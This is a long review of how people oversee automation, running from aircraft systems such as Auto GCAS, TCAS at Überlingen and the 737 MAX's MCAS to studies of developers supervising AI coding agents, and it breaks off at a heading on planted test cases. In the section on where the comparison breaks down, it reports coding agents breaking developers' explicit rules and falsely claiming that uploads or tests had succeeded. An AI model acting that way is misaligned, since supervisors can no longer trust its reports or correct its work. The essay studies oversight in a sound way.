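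The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If it predicts a crash, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a student pilot who blacked out in a hard turn. The system righted the aircraft as the student regained consciousness and joined in the recovery.

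Lockheed Martin credited the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots between late 2014 and about 2019, by which time more than 600 US Air Force F-16s had it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives nearly the same count, 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from ground collisions. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will also install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel will soon install it on its F-16s.

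These counts come from organisations that built the system, and each one rests on a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have hit the ground. That judgement is probably right in most cases, because the system acts so late that a pilot would have had almost no time to recover. The counts leave out needless activations, so they show only the system's benefit.

The system waits partly because pilots might switch it off if it activated needlessly too often. If we ignored that risk and supposed that a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a needless pull-up (an invented figure), the system should act whenever the chance of a crash is above about one in 1,000. But fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a system that acted this readily could keep interrupting them. Air Combat Command, the part of the Air Force that operates its fighters, therefore requires the system to activate only when it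 has to. Waiting gives pilots time to pull up by themselves, so a larger share of the remaining activations are necessary.

The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) reports that researchers from NASA, the Air Force and California State University judged that the system fit pilots' culture. They also wanted more research on misuse and disuse. For instance, a pilot who trusts the system might take more risks near the ground.

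Auto GCAS conflicts with Billings's principle less than it seems to, because a conscious pilot can override it and an unconscious pilot can't command anything anyway. The harder case is a disoriented pilot who feels sure that the aircraft is climbing when it is diving, because the override lets that pilot cancel the recovery. The Airbus A320's stall limit is stricter, but limits like this need good data, which the computers on Air France 447 lost.

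### Überlingen: two opposite orders

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling both while also guiding a delayed Airbus from a second screen. His colleague was resting, which management had allowed for years. Technicians had switched off his main telephone lines and a visual conflict warning, but he didn't know the warning was off.

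Both aircraft had a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS). The two systems coordinate so that one crew gets a command to climb and the other to descend. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), gives the times of the main events.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear a TCAS traffic warning |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
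| 36 | The Tupolev starts down; TCAS commands it to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller doesn't notice |
| 8 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on this flight, pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb. The instructor in charge answered that the controller was guiding them down. The two aircraft collided at just under 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

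The BFU found that the controller's instruction would have been enough to prevent the collision if TCAS had not reacted, and that the TCAS commands would have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed them. The danger came from one crew following the controller while the other followed TCAS. In a situation like this, having everyone follow the same source of instructions matters more than which source is more accurate.

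There was good reason to choose TCAS over the controller, because it gave the two crews compatible commands, which he couldn't see. He could learn of the Boeing's descent only from a radar picture that refreshed every 12 seconds or from a radio message, and a call from the Airbus overlapped with that message. The BFU accepted that pilots should make the final decision, but argued that a pilot has no better basis for this one than TCAS does.

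The rules did not make clear whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller. The Tupolev's flight manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and international guidance left room for the pilot's judgement. The Boeing's operator had based its training on US guidance, which was unambiguous about how to respond to TCAS. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) reports that seventeen months before the collision, two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people had already come within about 35 feet of each other after a controller contradicted TCAS.

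Three months after the Überlingen collision, the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever a controller says, unless doing so would be too dangerous. This recommendation fits Bainbridge's intermediate case, because pilots have about five seconds to begin the manoeuvre and need to have practised it.

TCAS itself could have been improved. It could reverse its commands if a crew flew the wrong way, but only under conditions that the two descending aircraft never met. Specialists at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, found that an existing modification would have produced a reversal, which would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had followed it. Designers who give a machine priority still have to plan for people who don't follow its commands.

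### Disagreements that pilots notice too late

The Tupolev's crew recognised the conflict between their two orders within three seconds. Pilots often take much longer to discover that their automation is doing something they don't want. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, call this an automation surprise. They drew on surveys, incident reports and simulator studies, in which crews asked questions such as "What is it doing now?"

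Many surprises involve modes, settings that change what a control does. On the A320's autopilot panel, for example, entering 33 could produce a descent at 3.3 degrees in one mode or at 3,300 feet a minute in another. At a typical approach speed, the second descent is about four times as steep. A pilot who has the wrong mode in mind makes a mode error. The automation can also change modes without a direct command, in response to sensor readings or the pilot's earlier entries.

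Woods and Sarter found that crews generally notice such a mismatch when the aircraft does something unexpected, such as flying past the point where it should have begun to descend, rather than from the displays. By then, they may have little time to recover. The risk is greatest when the automation does something it hasn't just been instructed to do, the pilots don't fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

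A right to veto is of little use under those conditions, because pilots can't veto an action they don't know about. Overruling the automation may also take more attention than they can spare. Woods and Sarter point out that the need to monitor, communicate and look things up rises as a situation gets worse, so a system that is awkward to instruct causes the most trouble in an emergency.

Most automation surprises end harmlessly. Pilots warn each other about particular features, avoid some of them, and learn when to switch the automation off. Woods and Sarter don't estimate how often surprises occur, so their work is better evidence about the conditions that produce them than about the size of the risk. They also reject the choice between blaming pilots and automation. Designers who answer that a system performed as designed overlook whether the crew could follow what it was doing.

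### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. To counteract this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail surface to push the nose down.

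In principle, the pilots had the final say. They could stop or reverse the tail surface's movement with switches on the control wheel, or use the cutout switches to turn off the motor that moved it. But if they used the switches on the wheel and the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Pilots therefore had to keep countering MCAS or recognise that only the cutout switches would end the cycle.

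On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave a reading about 20 degrees higher than the sensor on the other side. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time, but the last few corrections were too small, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault and landed safely. Their captain used the cutout switches to turn off the motor, saw the problem return when he turned it back on, and then turned it off for the rest of the flight.

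After the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency order that described the symptoms and told pilots to leave the switches in the cutout position. The order was not enough to ensure a recovery when the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 faced a similar sensor fault on 10 March 2019. They discussed the switches and apparently used them, but the nose was already so heavy that they had to keep pulling on the controls. The flight data suggest that the motor was on again about half a minute before impact. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

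The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined why the design had passed its safety assessment. Following FAA guidance, Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement, act immediately to counter it, and follow the procedure they had learned. On that basis, it classed an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The class determines which safety requirements a system has to meet, so the assumption about pilots affected how safe the system had to be.

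Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator by making the tail surface move, but it had not simulated a faulty sensor, which would have set off other alerts too. On the real flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. These alerts pointed to several possible problems and procedures. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how such alerts would affect the pilots' response.

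On all three flights, including the one that landed safely, the pilots responded differently from what Boeing had assumed. Three flights are too few to estimate how often crews would fail to recover, but they show that designers couldn't count on an immediate and correct response. Bainbridge's conditions for relying on a fast manual response were not met either. Before the first crash, pilots couldn't practise dealing with software they didn't know about, and Boeing had not tested the failure with all its effects.

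Among its seven recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA to have Boeing and other manufacturers reconsider any safety assessment that assumed pilots would respond promptly and correctly, taking into account every alert that could accompany the failure. It also asked the FAA to develop better ways to test such assumptions, and to require systems that help pilots see which action is most urgent when several alerts sound together.

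MCAS also shows why one protective system's success doesn't justify giving another the same authority. When Auto GCAS activates needlessly, it usually pulls a fighter away from the ground, whereas MCAS pushes an airliner towards it. MCAS was also meant for a situation that airline pilots rarely get into, so, as with warnings about rare errors, most of its activations could be false even if the sensors hardly ever failed.

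Boeing's planned revision reduced MCAS's authority. The system would compare both sensors and would not operate if they differed by 5.5 degrees or more, according to Air101 (2019). After operating once, it could not operate again unless the problem had been completely resolved. Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong but not which one, so the revised software leaves control to the pilots when the readings differ that much.

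## Do the same patterns appear in people who supervise AI agents?

The first experiments suggest that people who hand work to an AI agent are often too optimistic about noticing faults quickly and responding correctly. Boeing made much the same assumption about pilots. In one experiment, programmers failed to fix most of the faults that no test or alarm revealed, and they usually felt sure that the work was right. In another, paid testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. But the findings from control rooms apply only in part, because people who supervise agents see failures far more often than reactor operators do and usually have more time to deal with them.

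### Setting a goal and checking the result

Most of the evidence comes from programming. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, found that programming accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's public interface. A developer might ask a coding agent to add refunds to a billing program. The agent reads the existing code, changes several files, runs commands and tests, and reports that it has finished. The developer either approves commands one by one or lets the agent work and reviews the result.

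Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, typically worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped. Over the three months to January 2026, the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of work stretches rose from under 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits for the agent in advance, planned the work with it and reviewed what it produced, but they rarely watched it work. They mostly gave it small tasks that it finished quickly, so they were closer to inspectors than to control room operators. The interviews took place in mid-2025, and people who now leave agents running for hours may work differently.

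Few of these developers read everything the agent wrote. Some checked its plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others relied on passing tests, or skimmed the code for anything odd. When they didn't know the subject, they tended to trust the agent. One had released a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier. Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody could check everything, which is close to how Amalberti describes experts who ration their attention.

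### How does this compare with a control room?

| | Control room | Supervising a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Normal state | Known ranges for pressure, temperature and flow | Depends on what the person wants, which they may not have fully stated |
| Instruments | Panels designed in advance to show the state of the plant | Logs, changed lines of code, test results and the agent's own summary |
| Training | Licensed crews practise emergencies in simulators | People mostly learn on the job |
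| Time pressure | Some faults need a response within seconds | Most faults can wait for a review |
| Failures | Rare, and often accompanied by alarms | Ordinary faults are common; dangerous actions are rare; some faults give no signal |

The most basic difference is that an AI agent's work has no fixed normal state. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 real sessions for cases where a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and found 16,118. In 27% of these cases, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, often because the request left out something important. One developer asked for pagination and wanted separate pages to click through, but the agent built a page that kept loading as the user scrolled. Both designs are normal, so no alarm could have detected that the agent had built the wrong one.

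Better instruments can't fully make up for this. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) argues that developers need to understand the project to judge whether to intervene when an agent acts, and cites an argument that showing them everything the agent does is infeasible. People also differ in what they want to see. In interviews for *From Watching to Steering* (2026), some users cared mainly about the outcome, while others kept inspecting the record of the agent's steps to feel in control.

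Developers who supervise AI agents are usually under less time pressure than control room operators. In about 90% of the cases that Tang and colleagues found, the developer only wasted effort or lost trust. Just 11 cases caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as the loss of work that had no backup. A developer reviewing finished code is therefore more like a radiologist, whose image stays on the screen, than like a pilot. However, these are only the cases that developers noticed, and an unnoticed fault can do harm for much longer.

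Ordinary failures are also common, so rarity can't explain why people miss them. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. In the Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent's work, rejected it or reported a failure in about 46% of turns.

### Silent defects in finished code

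The most detailed experiment so far, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), tested what people do when a fault gives no signal. It gave 36 people who knew Python, most of them intermediate programmers, six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a silent defect, a fault that no failed test, alarm or other visible signal reveals. In the last two, it failed the supplied checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

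In a billing task, for example, the defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had resolved the defect than when they had not, averaging 4.30 against 4.12 in the first three tasks and 4.22 against 3.94 in the last three. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indicator of whether they had resolved the defect, averaging 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for unresolved ones.

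Most participants did check the code, but many of their checks could not have revealed the defect:

| What the participant did | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

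Participants fixed two more defects without such a targeted check. In 23 cases, participants checked only in a general way, for instance by asking the agent to check its own code. In Alexander's terms, the task description gave them an expected result, but they never produced the feedback to compare it with. In five other cases, the feedback was on the screen, but they didn't see what it meant.

One participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem worth much effort. Skipping checks for that reason could be sensible, but people who do so knowingly should be less sure of the result, and most of these participants were not less sure. Many probably thought they had checked enough.

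Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Finding and fixing a defect takes time, so we can't conclude that slowing down would have helped on the other tasks. People who resolved the defect also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% against 43%), which is consistent with reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart data didn't reliably indicate who would succeed.

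The order of the tasks seemed to matter too. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful for a short time, and that a single success may be enough to undo this. This would fit Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's finding that people monitored an automatic system much better when its reliability kept changing.

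However, the 9% comes from only six people, and the 50% from twelve. Participants resolved roughly 40% of silent defects when the visible failure came later in the same set of three tasks, so 50% is not much of an improvement. The 9% is the unusual figure, and a few weaker programmers among the six could have produced it, since beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%.

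The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty. Participants resolved the defect in 9 of 12 attempts at the billing task, but in only 1 of 12 at a task about overlapping class times. The difference between 50% and 9% remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but this doesn't correct for differences in skill. The overall rate of 39% applies only to these six defects and could be much higher or lower for others.

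After participants saw how their first three solutions had actually performed, their success rate rose from 28% to 51% on the last three. They checked about as often as before, but more of their checks led them to recognise the defect. Practice and suspicion may each explain some of the improvement. One participant concluded that there might be "a trap in the questions", though people at work seldom have such good reason to expect one.

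More experienced programmers did better, but people with more experience of AI agents did not. This supports Bainbridge's concern that people need the skills of a job to check an automatic system's work, and may lose those skills once they stop doing it themselves. Experienced users of coding agents share the concern. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 of them and found that 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code.

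### What do approval and interruption rates show?

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate doesn't show that people have stopped paying attention, because most requests are probably harmless. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 requested commands are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97%. Someone who refuses 30 commands at random also approves 97%, but lets about 29 of the dangerous ones through. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which could mean either that people read plans more carefully than commands or that plans need changing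 more often.

Telling these reviewers apart requires knowing which commands are dangerous. Anthropic therefore had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

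This is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, and the decline during a session resembles the one Mackworth found in long watches. Repetition could also explain the decline, since by then people have seen dozens of harmless requests in a row. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. They also weren't working on their own projects, and they might be more careful with code they cared about. Anthropic published the study in support of its decision to replace most permission requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so an independent replication would be valuable.

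Approval rates also leave out people who have turned off the requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off. These users bypassed a check that slowed them down, as did the hospital staff who kept spare copies of patients' barcodes.

Anthropic's February study gives more reason for optimism about experienced users. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

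That is plausible, but users may interrupt more often without being more vigilant. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing information or corrections, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. As Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more intervention. People who have used a product 750 times chose to keep using it, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

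Independent data match only some of these figures. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in about 4.5% of turns, while it stopped to ask for clarification in about 3%. Anthropic had reported that Claude Code stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The difference may be because Baumann and colleagues studied a smaller group, open-source developers who chose to publish their sessions.

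Records of corrections have the same weakness as the airline incident reports, because they include only errors that someone noticed. Tang and colleagues counted a problem only if the developer had objected or made a correction, so most errors that an agent fixed unprompted never entered their data. The data therefore don't establish that agents rarely catch their own errors, even though 91% of the visibly resolved problems needed the developer to object first and the agent corrected itself in only 3%.

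We can learn a little about unnoticed faults from the finished code. Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic security scanner on the changes that developers kept, so any possible vulnerability it found was one the developer had not caught. Changes written almost entirely by an agent introduced 0.47 possible vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for changes written by people. The agents may have written less secure code, the developers may have checked it less carefully, or the projects may have differed.

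### More work than people can check

An agent can produce work faster than its supervisor can review it. Vorwerck (2026) says in *Running auto mode in production*, another Anthropic publication, that approving every command becomes a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Reviewing only the finished result doesn't remove the problem. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that agents produced a lot of code that was harder to understand than their own. When the developers asked for a correction, they had to review everything again because the agent might have changed other parts too.

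When an agent writes better code but much more of it, the benefit can be lost because the developer can review only part of the output. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 lines of code a day with 10 defects, reviews all of it and catches six, so four get through. An agent then produces 4,000 lines a day with half as many defects per line, or 20 in total. The developer still has time to review only 1,000 lines, and catches three of the five defects in them. The other 17 defects get through, which is slightly more per line than before. The developer could catch more by reviewing the riskiest parts first, but has to know which parts those are.

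Science may face a similar problem. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question AI agents raise for science policy. If agents make it easier to propose hypotheses but not to test them, untested hypotheses will pile up.

Scientists could have such a backlog without checking their work any less well, because they might be testing more hypotheses than before but generating new ones even faster. An untested hypothesis does little harm as long as nobody treats it as established. Unreviewed code is riskier because people may already be using it.

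The checking bottleneck is a version of Bainbridge's point that designers leave operators with the tasks they can't automate. But a plant operator may have too little to do for most of a shift, while an agent's supervisor can have a queue of work to check all day. Such a supervisor is more likely to miss faults through haste than boredom.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Operators can learn how a control room's equipment fails because the room may stay much the same for years. AI agents change within months, so someone who learned last year which tasks an agent gets wrong may now be checking the wrong things. In February 2026, Anthropic cited an estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had about a 50% chance of completing programming tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Baumann and colleagues later cited a figure of 12 hours for coding agents.

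Improvement is also uneven, so an agent's success on a hard task doesn't guarantee success on an easy one. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the abilities of leading AI systems "jagged" for this reason. The kinds of problem also change. Tang and colleagues found that problems per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of them involved agents breaking the developer's explicit rules or misreporting their own work. Because the overall rate fell, these problems may not have become more common, but supervisors need to look for different things.

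Complacency is harder to identify when people supervise an agent that improves every few months. Moray's test compares how often people check a system with how often an ideal operator would, but the ideal rate changes as the agent improves, and nobody knows it precisely. Someone who checks less than last year may have become careless or may have adjusted sensibly to a better agent.

Unlike a valve, an agent can also describe its own work, which can help a supervisor considerably. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change, then used it to check whether the main parts were connected correctly. But 23% of the cases in Tang and colleagues' data involved an inaccurate report, such as a claim that an upload or a test had succeeded when it hadn't.

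Such a report can mislead a supervisor much like the valve indicator at Three Mile Island, which showed the command sent to the valve and not the valve's actual position. The report may be more persuasive than the indicator because it can include a fluent explanation of why it is correct. It is also not an independent check, since a misunderstanding that led the agent to write the wrong code can lead it to describe that code as correct. A supervisor learns more by looking at the uploaded file or running a test whose answer they already know.

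Programming may be one of the easier jobs to supervise, because people can run code and see what it does. Anthropic points out that checking an agent's work can take much more effort in law, medicine and finance. A lawyer can't run a contract to see whether it fails, and may not discover a defect until there is a dispute.

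## Which ways of supporting human overseers have been shown to work?

Practice with an automatic system that really fails is among the remedies with the clearest experimental support. People who had seen a system fail missed far fewer of its next failures than people who had only heard that it could fail. But most of this evidence comes from students in short simulations, and trials with people who supervise AI agents are scarce.

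### Practice with real failures

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students to supervise the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. When something went wrong, an automatic aid sounded an alarm, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The experimenters told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid worked perfectly throughout training. For the others, it failed to report two of the ten training faults, and the experimenters told these students which faults they had detected.

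In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it failed to report one. Later it failed to report another, and at the end it gave a wrong diagnosis.

| | Warning only | Warning and failures in training |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the first unreported fault | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second unreported fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

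Students who had seen failures in training also called up about a third more readings while everything seemed normal. The others caught up as soon as they had missed one fault themselves. The main benefit of training with failures is therefore that people check more readings from the start of the job, which is valuable if the first missed fault could kill someone.

The training helped only against the kind of failure that students had experienced. Those who had learned that the alarm could stay silent were no more sceptical of the aid's diagnoses. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, wrong diagnoses during training made people check diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not make them watch more closely when the alarm was silent. Trainers therefore need to include every important kind of failure, but they can't include failures nobody has foreseen.

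Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested 88 students on a similar simulation. Nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail (20.4%) followed a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, compared with two of the 44 who had met a wrong diagnosis at the start (4.5%). The number of correct diagnoses the aid had given in between, 5 or 20, made no significant difference.

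Getting people to look at the right readings is not always enough. Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had called up all the information that contradicted it, but four of these five seemed to have little or no awareness of what they saw.

This kind of training requires little beyond simulator time and the work of designing realistic failures. The main doubt is how long the benefit lasts, because both experiments tested people within hours of the failure, and an operator may go years before the next one.

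*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes more pessimistically that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Training made a difference in these experiments, but some of the trained students still made errors, so the results are consistent with the review's conclusion if "prevented" means eliminated.

A 2025 trial suggests that people trained to use AI can still be misled by its mistakes. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan with 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with access to advice from ChatGPT. Those given error-free advice scored about 85%, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73%. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped.

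The closest recent parallel to practice with failures is the experiment in which programmers fixed more silent defects after seeing how their first solutions had performed. Some of the improvement may have come simply from practice.

### Handing the task back for a while

Having operators briefly do the automated job themselves can also restore their attention. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, used a flight simulation like the one in the 1993 experiment on steady automation, with an automatic routine monitoring the engines. In the middle of the second of three half-hour sessions, one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been detecting too few of the routine's failures took over. Comparison groups left the monitoring to the routine throughout.

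All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual control, both groups that had done the task by hand detected significantly more failures than the comparison groups. Returning the task only to people who need it lets the others keep their automatic help, but it requires measuring how well each person is monitoring.

The operator has more work during the manual period, and something can go wrong at each handover, so a plant would have to choose a quiet time for manual control. The experiment ended 40 minutes after the manual period, too soon to show how often an operator would need another one. We also can't tell how much of the benefit came from doing the task and how much from the interruption, which may have reminded people to pay attention.

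Bainbridge recommended regular manual control mainly to preserve skill, which fades over months or years. A 90-minute experiment can't test whether it does. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) similarly proposes that people who review AI-written software regularly practise without AI, and that their organisation measure how many planted faults they can find unaided. This is a sensible way to find out whether reviewers are losing their skills, but the proposal hasn't been tested.

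### Showing how sure the system is

An operator who knows only that an aid is right 80% of the time can't tell which cases to check. Suppose the aid is right in 95% of 500 easy cases and 65% of 500 hard ones, so it makes 25 errors on the easy cases and 175 on the hard ones. An operator with time to check 500 cases would find about 100 errors by choosing at random, but 175 by checking the hard ones. If the aid shows a confidence level for each case, the operator can pick out the hard ones.

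In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator, using a decision aid to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw continual updates of its confidence. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

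This is better evidence than most of the training studies provide, because the participants were experienced pilots and the experiment measured stalls rather than opinions. It is less clear how well the result carries over to AI systems whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. If a system reports high confidence in wrong answers, showing that confidence will direct people away from the errors. In the example above, an operator who checks only the hard cases misses all 25 errors in the easy ones.

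Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) tested how well people could judge whether a language model's answers were correct. People generally overestimated the answers' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people judged the answers more accurately. The study measured people's beliefs, so it doesn't show whether they would make better decisions.

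Wrong information about reliability can do considerable harm. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers checked AI-drafted briefs, 30% of which contained an error. When the reviewers knew the correct error rate, all 40 reviews included at least one check of the underlying data, and no wrong figure reached the client. When they were told the rate was 3%, 29 of 40 reviews included no such check, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Reviewers corrected the error whenever they looked up a line that exposed it, so the wrong figures got through entirely because of a lack of checking. The experiment doesn't address how people search when errors really are rare.

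### Holding people accountable

People may check more carefully if they expect to have to justify their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 with the simulated flying task described earlier. Students who were accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance missed fewer unflagged events and followed fewer wrong instructions than students who weren't accountable for anything. Making students accountable for tracking the target or responding quickly did not reduce these errors.

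Many organisations measure speed because it is easy to count, but this result suggests that measuring it won't make people check more carefully. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overruling the system should not harm the careers of people with throughput targets. Otherwise, a reviewer who stops to investigate a doubtful case may look less productive than one who approves everything.

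The effect may also be weaker among professionals. In a 1998 simulator study of 25 airline pilots, Mosier and colleagues found that telling pilots they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they might have been more careful pilots anyway. Accountability could also make people reject good advice to protect themselves, so an organisation should count unnecessary rejections as well as missed errors.

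### A judgement before the answer, or an explanation after it

If people form their own opinion before they see an AI system's answer, they have something to compare it with. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and two other ways of slowing people down. They asked 199 people to choose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some had to answer first and could then revise their answer, some had to ask for the AI's advice, and some had to wait for the advice to appear. Together, these three groups followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation immediately.

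People gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance on wrong advice, so a company that chose a design based on user ratings could easily choose a bad one. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. Because the main comparison combined three designs, it is weaker evidence for having people answer before they see the advice than for slowing them down.

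Recent studies show that people can still be misled by an AI's answer after giving their own. In the aircraft identification study and the study of pathologists estimating tumour cells, some participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's. Penda's program also commented on notes that clinicians had already written, and the clinicians made fewer errors. But none of these studies had a group that saw the AI's answer first, so they can't show how much the order matters.

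A reviewer who has to work out every answer alone saves little time by having the AI. An organisation could reduce this work by asking for an independent judgement only in a random sample of cases, or only in those where an error would be serious.

Letting reviewers read an AI's reasoning may not help them find flaws, because a wrong answer can come with a convincing explanation. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice on the sentiment of product reviews and on questions from a law school admission test. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve their results.

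Explanations can work better when they make the answer easy to check. In experiments with mazes, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that people relied less on wrong answers if an explanation greatly reduced the effort of checking a difficult maze. A lawyer can check an AI system's claim about a contract more easily if the system points to the exact line than if it writes a paragraph about why the contract is sound, which mostly adds claims to take on trust. A designer can judge an explanation by how much faster it lets a reviewer discover that an answer is wrong.

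### Planting test cases

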